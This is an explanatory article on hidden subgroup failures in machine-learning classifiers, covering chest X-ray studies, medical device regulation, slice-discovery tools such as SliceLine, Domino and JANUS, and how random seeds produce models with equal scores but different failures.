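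They also trained models to outline the pneumothorax, which requires locating it rather than just noticing a tube. For small pneumothoraces, the best model's outlines had an overlap score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.31 without a tube and 0.25 with one. The images without a tube were therefore no harder to outline, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap in detection. The eight models differed in design and earlier training, which suggests the cause lies in the X-rays they all learned this task from.

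### Rare, subtle and badly labelled subgroups

A misleading clue such as the drain can make a model do badly on a subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that a model may also do badly because the subgroup is rare, its labels are inaccurate or its visual features are subtle.

They tested the effects of rarity and bad labels on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 everyday images in 20 classes, each with five equally common subclasses. They trained a network on the 20 classes and measured its accuracy on each subclass. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on its whole class. To check whether chance could explain such differences, they shuffled the subclass labels within each class. This reduced the variance in accuracy between subclasses by 66% on average, so most of that variance came from real differences between the images.

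Next, they removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%, but accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%. In another experiment, they gave a quarter of the mountain pictures random labels. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the whole class of outdoor scenes fell from 87% to 82%.

In three X-ray datasets, they found subgroups of patients on which the classifiers performed worse. The table shows the AUC for two of the datasets and the sensitivity for the hip fracture dataset. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a fracture whom the classifier identifies.

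| X-ray task | Measure | Overall | A strong subgroup | A weak subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 (with drain) | 0.77 (without drain) |
| Abnormal bones and joints | AUC | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal implants) | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 99.7% (pertrochanteric, the most common location) | 91.1% (cervical, through the neck of the thigh bone) |

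The hip-fracture classifier came from an earlier study that used X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, and it had an overall AUC of 0.994. It missed about 12 of 643 fractures. About 7 of the missed fractures were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. The weak subgroups differed significantly from the overall result in sensitivity at the threshold chosen for use, but not in AUC, so calculating a separate AUC for each subgroup might not have revealed the weakness.

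The results for bones and joints show that a classifier can do poorly on a common subgroup. Metal implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal cases, but metal stands out on an X-ray, and the classifier detected them best. Degenerative joint disease was much more common, at 43%, and had the lowest AUC. Radiologists had produced the labels during their normal work, and a later review found that they had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that do not matter for the patient. They also doubt that this weakness matters much clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

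### Three ways to find a hidden subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding subgroups on which a classifier performs poorly. All three work on the test set, so nobody has to relabel the much larger training set.

The first, which they call schema completion, is to list subgroups more fully in advance and label the test images accordingly, as they did for hip fractures. Professional bodies could agree on standard lists for manufacturers to use. But a list includes only the subgroups its compilers think of, and a new treatment can make it outdated. Labelling every relevant combination of diagnosis, patient and image type may also be impossible in practice. Even when labels exist, researchers may not use them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention a skin-disease dataset that has more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, but the published results cover only the top-level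 ones.

A list may also contain a group that is only correlated with the real cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigates why classifiers detect pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other. The difference was significant in the original data, where drains were more common in one sex, but not after the researchers balanced the data by drains. This suggests that adding more X-rays of the disadvantaged sex would not fix the main problem, though it does not prove that the difference disappeared.

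In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for patterns. This method revealed the drain problem, and it did not require anyone to suspect drains beforehand. However, the expert has to notice the pattern. If a dangerous condition is rare, the test set may contain only two or three missed cases of it, which are easy to overlook among hundreds of other errors.

Software can also search for subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering, which sorts images into a chosen number of groups by similarity. They compared images using the numbers that the network computes just before its final answer, tried two to five groups, and looked for pairs of groups with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. For bone and joint images, the method largely failed to separate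 the known subgroups.

The pneumothorax result was easy to interpret because Oakden-Rayner had already labelled the drains. Without those labels, someone would have had to work out how the two groups differed by looking at the images. Clustering also cannot find a subgroup if the network's internal numbers do not separate it from other images, and some medically important differences do not show up on an X-ray.

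### Fifteen subgroups in an enlarged-heart classifier

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a more advanced search on a much larger scale. They trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using CheXpert Plus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient and image records. They used 80% of the images for training, 10% to choose the model and find the subgroups, and the remaining 22,281 for testing. The classifier was 87% accurate on the test images.

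To find subgroups, they described each image using features from CLIP, a general-purpose model for images and text, and added the classifier's own prediction. They then fitted a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups, with 15 groups. This step does not use the correct diagnoses, so a hospital could assign new patients to the groups before anyone knows whether the classifier is right.

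Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered subgroups. Across 17 groups based on recorded information such as sex, age, race and the direction of the X-ray beam, it ranged only from 80% to 94%. Much of this difference could come from how common the condition was in each group, however. If a share p of the patients in a group have an enlarged heart, then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

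where specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the classifier correctly clears. For all patients together, sensitivity was 47% and specificity 94%. The share with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across the discovered subgroups. If sensitivity and specificity were the same in every subgroup, accuracy would still fall from 90% at the low end of this range to 65% at the high end. Across the recorded groups, where the share ranged only from 10% to 24%, accuracy would vary by less than 7 percentage points.

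Bissoto and colleagues accept that prevalence, the share of patients with the condition, may explain part of the range in accuracy. They argue that it cannot explain all of it, because sensitivity, specificity and AUC also varied widely and do not depend directly on prevalence. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered subgroups, compared with 39% to 60% across the recorded ones. The AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. After correction for multiple comparisons, 7 of the 15 discovered subgroups differed significantly from all other patients in sensitivity, and 10 differed significantly in specificity.

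But the grouping method can produce some of these differences, because it uses the classifier's predictions. In A5, the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, the classifier predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image. It therefore found 98% of the enlarged hearts in the subgroup but cleared only 2% of the patients without one. Any group selected for positive predictions will have high sensitivity and low specificity. A5 was also the only subgroup whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining patients, and none of the recorded characteristics explained why. The classifier performs badly on these images, but A5 may not correspond to any recognisable kind of patient.

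Subgroup A0, which is associated with men with a high body mass index, is easier to interpret and arguably more worrying. Accuracy there was 89%, slightly above the overall figure, yet the classifier found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. Accuracy was high because few patients in the subgroup had the condition and the classifier correctly cleared most of the others, so looking for weak subgroups by accuracy alone would not have revealed A0. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends to about 20%, which is still less than half the overall sensitivity.

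To check that the method can find real subgroups, Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. In the training data, each mark appeared in 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the rest. The method separated all four combinations: no mark, either mark alone, and both. This test was fairly easy because they designed the marks to affect the classifier strongly. With real images, the subgroups depended partly on the tools. When they replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, the differences in performance were similar, but 4 of the 15 subgroups were associated with lung disease, compared with none before.

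Bissoto and colleagues also tried to improve the classifier's performance on subgroup A10, which had the second-lowest accuracy and included many images showing pacemakers. They retrained the classifier with a method that reduces the error of the worst-performing group, using membership of A10 in place of pacemaker labels. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so a gain of this size could easily be due to chance. They present the experiment as a proof of concept.

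For subgroups that nobody can yet explain or repair, they recommend sending patients to a specialist instead of relying on the classifier. This would be practical for a small number of patients, but less so for many. They also caution that the associations they found do not establish causes. For example, A4 and A14 both contained many images with tubes or other support devices, but the classifier's sensitivity was 39% in A4 and 15% in A14, and the records did not explain the difference.

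### Subgroup reporting for medical devices

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded in 2020 that regulators should not certify a model without careful tests for hidden stratification. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them. Its 2025 draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, acknowledges that good results in some subgroups "may mask lower performance in other subgroups" when testers measure performance only across the whole population. It also describes how a model can learn features peculiar to its training data and irrelevant to the disease.

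The FDA recommends that manufacturers plan a subgroup analysis by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, imaging equipment and any other factor that could distort the results. The last category would cover chest drains only if the manufacturer already suspected that they mattered. A manufacturer without demographic data should explain why the data are missing and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

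The FDA expects a study to include enough members of a subgroup for a statistically conclusive result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, it asks only for "reasonable numbers of patients". This keeps studies affordable, but a good result for a small subgroup may prove little, as with the 50 wheelchair users.

The recommendations are not binding and were still a draft in October 2026. An earlier FDA list of planned guidance had placed the final version in its second tier. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing the guidance is now one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

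Bissoto and colleagues explain that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep monitoring a device's performance and safety after it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk medical AI, including rules on data, robustness and human oversight. Bissoto and colleagues propose that manufacturers use subgroup discovery to meet these requirements. The software would assign each new patient to a subgroup and warn the doctor if the classifier had performed poorly on that subgroup in earlier tests.

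Published evidence on devices already in use is limited. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 4% had information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% on age subgroups. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) examined all AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and only 3 had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small, uniform groups of patients and few subgroup analyses.

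## Software that searches for failing subgroups

The clustering that separated X-rays with and without chest drains is an early example of slice discovery, the automatic search for groups of inputs on which a model fails more often than average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a paper from Apple, give the usual criterion. A group S is an error slice if

mean loss in S − mean loss over all inputs > τ

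where τ is a threshold that the user chooses. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the mean loss is simply the error rate. With τ set to 10 percentage points, the wheelchair users in the detector C example qualify easily, because the detector misses 40% of them and 1% of all pedestrians.

The criterion alone is too easy to satisfy. Anyone can put all of a model's errors into one group, which then has an error rate of 100%, but this does not show what the errors have in common or which future inputs will fail. A useful slice must also be coherent, meaning that its members share a property a person can recognise. Some programs ensure this by building slices from already recorded attributes. Others first group inputs by similarity, then look for a description of each group.

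### Combinations of recorded attributes

*SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) searches tables in which each row is an input and each column is an attribute, such as the weather or the distance to a pedestrian. A slice is any combination of attribute values joined by "and", for example "night and rain and more than 30 metres away". Even 20 yes-or-no attributes give about 3.5 billion combinations, since each attribute can be yes, no or left out.

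The program gives each slice a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all inputs / inputs in slice − 1)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The complete test set always scores 0, and the program returns the highest-scoring slices with scores above 0. In the test of detector C, wheelchair users were 50 of the 10,000 pedestrians, and their miss rate was 40 times the overall rate. With α at 0.95, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, this slice scores 0.95 × 39 − 0.05 × 199, or about 27. With α at 0.5, it scores −80, and the program does not return it.

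The default minimum size is 32 inputs or 1% of the test set, whichever is larger. Here that means 100 people, which would exclude these wheelchair users whatever the value of α. An engineer worried about small groups has to lower this limit.

SliceLine starts with single attributes, then tries pairs, then combinations of three, and so on. It can skip most combinations because adding a condition never makes a slice larger or increases its number of errors. If "night and rain" contains too few inputs, so does every slice that adds another condition. SliceLine also calculates the best score that any refinement of a slice could reach, and drops the slice if that score cannot beat those of the best slices found so far. One dataset had 192 million rows and about 76 million distinct attribute values, of which only 209 were common enough to consider. A cluster of computers searched all combinations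 of up to six of these in 42 minutes. Within that depth, the search is certain to find the highest-scoring slices.

However, SliceLine can find only subgroups that the data's columns describe. The records for a photograph may include the time and place but not whether the pedestrian was carrying an umbrella.

### Clusters of similar images

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for images without such records. For example, a network that checks street photos for pedestrians might usually miss people under open umbrellas, in a dataset where nobody has labelled the umbrellas.

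Domino first converts every photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the photo's position in a space where similar images are close together. It uses a model such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and can therefore place phrases in the same space. A photo of someone under an umbrella lies near other such photos and near the word "umbrella".

Next, Domino sorts the photos into clusters using the embedding, the correct label and the network's prediction. How well a photo fits a cluster depends on the product

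size of cluster × fit of embedding × (share with this label)^γ × (share with this prediction)^γ

Suppose a network answers "no pedestrian" for a photo of a person under an umbrella. It gives this answer for 2% of the photos in a cluster of ordinary street scenes with pedestrians, and for 80% of those in a second cluster. With γ at 1, the prediction makes the photo 40 times as likely to belong to the second cluster. With γ at 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues chose, the factor is 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶. A factor this large is reasonable because an embedding with more than a hundred numbers can easily produce factors of that size too. When they instead appended each image's loss to its embedding and used ordinary clustering, the method often failed, probably because the other numbers outweighed the loss. If γ is too high, though, the clusters may collect errors that have nothing else in common.

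The program fits 25 clusters by alternately assigning photos to them and recalculating them, and the missed umbrella photos gradually collect in one cluster. It then keeps the clusters in which labels and predictions differ most. In the umbrella cluster, 95% of the photos contain a pedestrian, but the network reports a pedestrian in only 20%.

Finally, Domino looks for a phrase that describes the cluster. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for "person", "umbrella" and "night". The average for the umbrella cluster is (0.9, 0.7, 0.1), and the average for the whole class (all photos with pedestrians) is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). If Domino compared phrases directly with the cluster average, "person" would score 0.9 and "umbrella" 0.7, so it would choose "person", which applies to every photo in the class. Domino therefore subtracts the class average first, which leaves (0, 0.6, 0), and "umbrella"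 has the highest score. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and none of them has such a simple meaning. Domino can only choose from a list of phrases that someone supplies, so a list without umbrellas would produce a different description.

In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the method on 1,235 cases in which a model had a known weak slice. They created the weaknesses by making a subgroup rare in training, giving it wrong labels or letting the model rely on a misleading clue. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. In everyday photos, it ranked the right name for the slice or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give users "a false sense of security".

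People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a slice. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people slices from Domino and a similar program, PlaneSpot, and asked them to describe where an object detector fails. For comparison, they also saw random samples of the detector's errors. Johnson and colleagues then tested 180 of the descriptions by collecting up to 40 new images that matched each one and measuring the detector's accuracy on them. People's descriptions were correct more often with the two programs than with random errors. However, different people often described the same slice differently, and a description that matched most images in a slice was no more likely to be correct than one that matched few. For example, if a slice is full of umbrellas, the detector may still handle most umbrellas well and fail only on those in heavy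 rain.

### Newer methods

Researchers usually evaluate newer methods with precision@10. They take a slice they know to be weak, find the discovered slice that matches it best, and calculate what share of the discovered slice's ten most typical members belong to the known slice.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that Domino's descriptions come from a separate model and may be unrelated to why the network failed. They use a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts a person can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then bases its answer only on these. Their program alters each predicted concept in turn and measures how much the answer changes. It then clusters the misclassified images by the most influential concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

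They compared the methods on four sets of images with known weaknesses. In the table, purity is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the known slice.

| Task | Domino, precision@10 | CB-SLICE, precision@10 | Domino, purity | CB-SLICE, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds on misleading backgrounds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Sex of a person from a face photo | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
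| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

In the bird images, about six of the ten most typical members of Domino's slices belonged to the known weak groups, but only a quarter of all members did. An engineer who looked at only the ten most typical images would overestimate how much of the slice belonged to those groups. Konforti and colleagues think their method does better mainly because it forms slices only from misclassified images.

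The concepts can also help separate causes. In one slice of the digit task, the network consistently misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2 and therefore output 5 instead of 6. In another, it recognised both digits as 1 but gave the wrong sum, because most such pairs in its training data had been red and these were not. Developers would need more varied examples of the digit 3 to fix the first slice and more pairs of ones in other colours to fix the second. The main drawback is that someone has to provide complete and accurate concept labels. Developers also have to train a concept bottleneck model, and its weaknesses may differ from those of the network they plan to deploy.

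GH-ESD, Apple's method, tests object detectors, which can find one object in an image and miss another. A language model generates hypotheses about where the detector fails, some from general knowledge of the task and some from descriptions of the images. A second model, which handles images and text, scores each object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits a hypothesis such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The program keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

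Zhang and colleagues tested GH-ESD on more than 12,000 images. Experts had defined 21 weak slices for detection, and annotators had spent 1,500 hours marking the objects. GH-ESD's Precision@10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of automatically generated tags. GH-ESD produced 102 slices, 74% of which related to one of the experts' slices, compared with 36% of the 3,666 slices HiBug2 produced. Tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" do not show which object is in front of which, and thousands of combinations are too many for a person to inspect.

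The results also helped improve a detector. Fine-tuning it on bicycle images raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to images that matched the hypothesis about partly hidden bicycles raised it to 33.6.

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to chest X-rays by combining each image with the radiologist's report and the technical data that the X-ray machine stores. Liu and colleagues built three kinds of weakness into classifiers and ran each experiment 100 times. For an enlarged-heart classifier that had seen few side views, precision@10 was 0.62 with images alone and 0.91 with the technical data alone, which is unsurprising because the technical data include the direction of the view. For a classifier that had learned from wrong labels, the technical data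 alone reached only 0.36, and more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. Only three of the seven combinations of data did better than a simple count of the affected images among all errors. Liu and colleagues attribute the instability partly to the small number of affected images, about 60 in each test set of 300. Raising their share from 20% to 30% improved results for every combination.

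The choice of embedding can also hide a weakness. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, point out that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation such as image noise, so an embedding may leave out the irregularity that causes the errors. They instead grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each contains, which reflects sharpness, noise and the type of device. For comparison, they also divided the X-rays at random into groups with the same sizes and the same mix of diagnoses. The classifier's performance varied more between the groups based on detail than between the random groups, in some cases almost twice as much.

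### Groups that look bad by chance

The main objection to slice discovery is that a program examining thousands of groups will find some with high error rates even if the errors are random. An engineer may mistake these random errors for a systematic error.

Suppose a model errs at random on 10% of its inputs. A slice of 100 inputs then has about a 0.2% chance of containing 20 or more errors, at least twice the average rate. In one census dataset, SliceLine evaluated 27,288 combinations of three attributes. Among that many slices of 100 inputs, about 54 would be expected to contain 20 or more errors by chance alone, and SliceLine would put these at the top of its list.

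Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely because their program, SliceLine, returns only a few slices, usually requires them to be large, and leaves people to inspect the results. Returning only the worst slices does not help, since these are the most likely to rank high by chance. Requiring large slices does help when the table is large. The census data have 2.5 million rows, so each slice contained at least 24,000, and chance would shift a 10% error rate in such a slice by less than one percentage point. Test sets with a few hundred examples are too small for this protection. SliceFinder, the earlier program that inspired SliceLine, tests each slice for statistical significance and limits false discoveries.

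Common evaluations of slice discovery barely measure this problem. Precision@10 counts only the discovered slice that best matches each known one, so returning many false slices as well does not lower a program's score. Zhang and colleagues report how many of their slices are relevant, but they replaced all predictions outside the experts' slices with correct answers. Their test set therefore contains none of the scattered errors that could mislead a search.

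Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for checking candidate patterns before anyone reports them. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It randomly divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, it calculates the difference in error rate between the discovery examples that have the property and those that do not.

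It then creates decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels of a property among the examples. A decoy has the same number of examples in each group as the real property, but no connection to the errors except by chance. If L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a given threshold is

(L / K) × decoys that pass / real properties that pass

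For example, suppose 5 of 40 properties and 4 of 200 decoys pass a threshold of 25 percentage points. Since 2% of the decoys pass, about 2% of the 40 properties, or 0.8, should pass by chance. The estimated share of chance passes is therefore 0.8 out of 5, or 16%. At 30 points, 4 properties and 1 decoy pass, and the estimate falls to 5%. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is no more than 10%.

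JANUS then checks the properties that pass against the holdout set, which it did not use to select them. It confirms a property only if the same group again has the higher error rate and the difference is at least 10 percentage points.

Repantis and colleagues used the procedure to examine the errors of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on three sets of questions. They wrote the first set, in which each question asked for a code that the model had to look up in linked tables. The other two were samples from public tests: MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which has multiple-choice questions about long texts. They also simulated how often JANUS would report a pattern when none existed, and how often it would confirm a real difference of 15 points.

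| Questions | Correct answers | Properties tested | Confirmed | Chance of a false report if no pattern exists | Chance of confirming a real 15-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 102 of 160 | 10 | 6 | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 84 of 150 | 7 | 0 | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 56 of 115 | 41 | 0 | 8.5% | 3.8% |

Five of the six confirmed patterns involved questions that needed three lookups instead of one to get from a project to its code. The model got 65% of these questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. In several cases it returned a code from an intermediate table, as if it had stopped too early. The five patterns overlap and probably reflect a single weakness in handling the extra lookups, which Repantis and colleagues had built into the questions. In the sixth pattern, the error rate was lower when the necessary rows were near the end of the tables.

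In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one exceeded the 95th percentile of the decoys. Its difference fell from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 points in the holdout set, so no property was confirmed.

SliceLine, by contrast, found groups in LongBench v2 with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. The worst group combined three properties. JANUS tested properties only one at a time on this benchmark, so it neither confirmed nor refuted that combination. Its failure to confirm any pattern is also only weak evidence that none exists, because a single real pattern would need a difference of about 46 percentage points on LongBench v2, or 36 on MuSiQue, to have an 80% chance of being confirmed. On LongBench v2, JANUS was more likely to report a pattern when none existed than to confirm a real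 15-point difference.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, is an alternative to decoys. It selected the same six patterns at the 10% level and none on the public tests. Combined with the same holdout check, it produced a false report in at most 1.6% of simulations without real patterns. JANUS had a higher rate partly because it used few decoys. Increasing their number from 100 to 1,000 on LongBench v2 reduced the rate from 8.4% to 3.7%.

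Researchers in other fields take similar precautions. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) uses 1,000 runs on surgical patients to estimate how exceptional a false subgroup can look, then compares real findings with the resulting distribution. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), which covers models that predict medical risks, warns that results for small subgroups are often hard to reproduce. It recommends checking them in independent data and testing whether the overall pattern holds without the smallest groups.

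Such precautions make rare slices harder to find, just as correcting for many tests did with small groups of pedestrians. In the MuSiQue analysis, a property had to apply to between 10% and 90% of the questions, so JANUS would not have tested a property that applied to only 1%.

### Conditions missing from the data

Correcting for chance does not help with a condition that is missing from the data. If no photo shows a wheelchair user, a program cannot calculate an error rate for wheelchair users, because SliceLine has no rows about them to combine and Domino has no images of them to cluster. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage of the test data limits every search of this kind.

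Methods that start from hypotheses can reveal some gaps in the data. A language model can propose "person in a wheelchair" even if the data contains none. If no image matches, the program cannot test the hypothesis, but engineers learn what they need to collect. GH-ESD, for example, found too few examples of cars largely hidden by trees to draw a conclusion. This works only for conditions that the language model proposes, and Zhang and colleagues do not expect its list to be complete.

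Engineers can also create a missing condition artificially. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, examined classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. The test images are composites of cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds. The classifiers correctly identified 92.0% of water birds shown on water, so a search for high error rates would miss this group. Mansouri then moved the same birds onto other backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% on different water backgrounds, which shows that the editing itself did little harm. It fell to 40.6% on land backgrounds.

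This collection also includes images of water birds on land, so a search of the whole set could have found the weakness. If the test images had shown water birds only on water and land birds only on land, the classifiers would have scored above 90% on water birds, and no search of the images would have shown that the classifiers depended on the background. Mansouri's test would still have revealed this dependence, but only because he suspected the background and knew what to replace it with.

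## Models with equal test scores and different failures

Slice discovery looks for the weak spots of one trained model. If developers retrain the model on the same data with a different random seed, its weak spots can change while its accuracy stays the same. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2020) examined this in image recognition, medicine and language processing. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many distinct models that score equally well on data held out from training.

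Suppose every stop sign in a dataset is both red and octagonal. A network can learn to recognise the signs by their colour or by their shape, and either solution scores perfectly on test images from the same source. Neither the data nor the score favours one solution, so the random seed may determine which one the network learns. Under coloured street lighting, a network that relies on colour may miss signs that a network relying on shape still finds. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their training procedure enforces. Here the developers want a network that works in any light, but they train it only to give correct answers on the images they have.

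This differs from the chest-drain problem, which affected all eight models that Li and colleagues tested, so training with another seed would probably not have helped. An underspecified procedure produces some models that fail in a given condition and others that work in it.

### Image, eye and skin classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed. The 50 networks had practically the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs. D'Amour and colleagues then gave them stress tests, each designed to probe a particular requirement, using photographs with added pixelation or motion blur, or with altered contrast or brightness. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between networks by orders of magnitude more than on the ordinary photographs. A network's accuracy on one kind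 of corruption also poorly predicted its accuracy on another. The pattern was similar for 30 larger BiT networks, which had already learned from a much bigger image collection and differed only in the seed of their final training stage.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured the effect in 1,000 smaller networks, also trained on ImageNet. After removing the variation caused by the limited number of test images, he estimated a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Among 50 such networks, the most and least accurate on sketches would typically differ by more than a percentage point.

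Each medical experiment used ten models. The eye models looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. Their AUC varied more between seeds on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. The skin models recognised common skin conditions from photographs. Their overall accuracy was stable, but their accuracy on patients with particular skin types varied more.

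D'Amour and colleagues plotted both medical results as multiples of the spread on the ordinary test, which shows relative instability but not how many patients a bad random seed would affect. The evidence for skin is also weaker, because only one skin type, type IV, gave a statistically significant result (p = 0.03), and testing several groups makes one such result fairly likely by chance.

### How a random seed becomes a fixed fault

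Jordan also trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images in ten classes. On one test image, 36.2% of the trained networks gave the correct class. Across training runs, the error on this image behaves like the toss of a biased coin, but each trained network always gives the same answer for it.

A fault that affects a single image hardly matters, but one that affects a whole condition does. The spread between seeds helps to tell these apart, since

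variance of true error rate = average covariance between errors on two randomly drawn images

If errors on different images are independent across seeds, the covariance is zero. Networks trained with different seeds then fail on different images but are about equally good overall. Jordan found that errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images were almost independent in this way. Of the networks, 60.7% classified a second image correctly, so 21.97% would get both images right if errors were independent, and 21.83% did. The larger variance on sketches means that a network that gets one sketch wrong is somewhat more likely to get others wrong, so that network has a systematic weakness on sketches.

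In a fictional example, a company trains a pedestrian detector ten times, each time with a different random seed. All ten detectors miss about 1% of pedestrians in the ordinary test. In heavy rain, eight of them miss 5% and two miss 40%. Across training runs, the miss rate in rain is random, with an average of 12% and a one-in-five chance of being 40%. But the company installs only one detector. If it chooses one of the two worse ones, every car it sells will miss 40% of pedestrians in heavy rain until the company replaces the software.

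### Why the overall score cannot tell them apart

If 10 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the company's test set appear in heavy rain, a bad detector will miss about 4 of them on average and a good one about 0.5. This difference changes the total miss rate by 0.035 percentage points, while sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. A test set with no rain would not show the difference.

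Choosing the model with the highest score does not solve the problem either. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and those with the luckiest seeds exceeded 95%. He split the test images in half and selected the quarter of the networks that scored highest on one half. On the other half, these networks were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average, so their high scores had been almost entirely due to luck.

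One exception is BERT-large, a language model from 2018, which Jordan trained 1,000 times on a sentence-comparison task. The true accuracy of the trained models had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, ten times that of the smaller BERT-base. An ordinary test can reveal that some of these training runs had gone wrong, but it cannot distinguish between models that are equally good on ordinary data.

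Models with equal scores can also disagree on many individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two models that are each 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of cases. This is the lowest agreement possible, because two models with that accuracy must both be right on at least 20% of cases. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) used four methods to estimate which parts of the input influenced a network's answers, and found that networks with similar performance may rely on different features.

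### Stress tests, constraints and several seeds

D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers define stress tests for any model they intend to use in the real world. In a stress test with 1,000 pedestrians in heavy rain, a good detector from the example would miss about 50 and a bad one about 400, so the company could easily reject the two bad ones. It should then test its chosen detector on new rain images, because the best score of ten on one test set is again partly due to luck.

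Developers can also add constraints that rule out some unwanted solutions. D'Amour and Heller mention data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples), pretraining on other data, and building knowledge of cause and effect into the model. For the stop signs, developers could randomly change the colours in the training images, which would penalise a network that relies on colour. This works only for an ambiguity that someone has noticed, and it can remove useful information, such as the colour of a traffic light.

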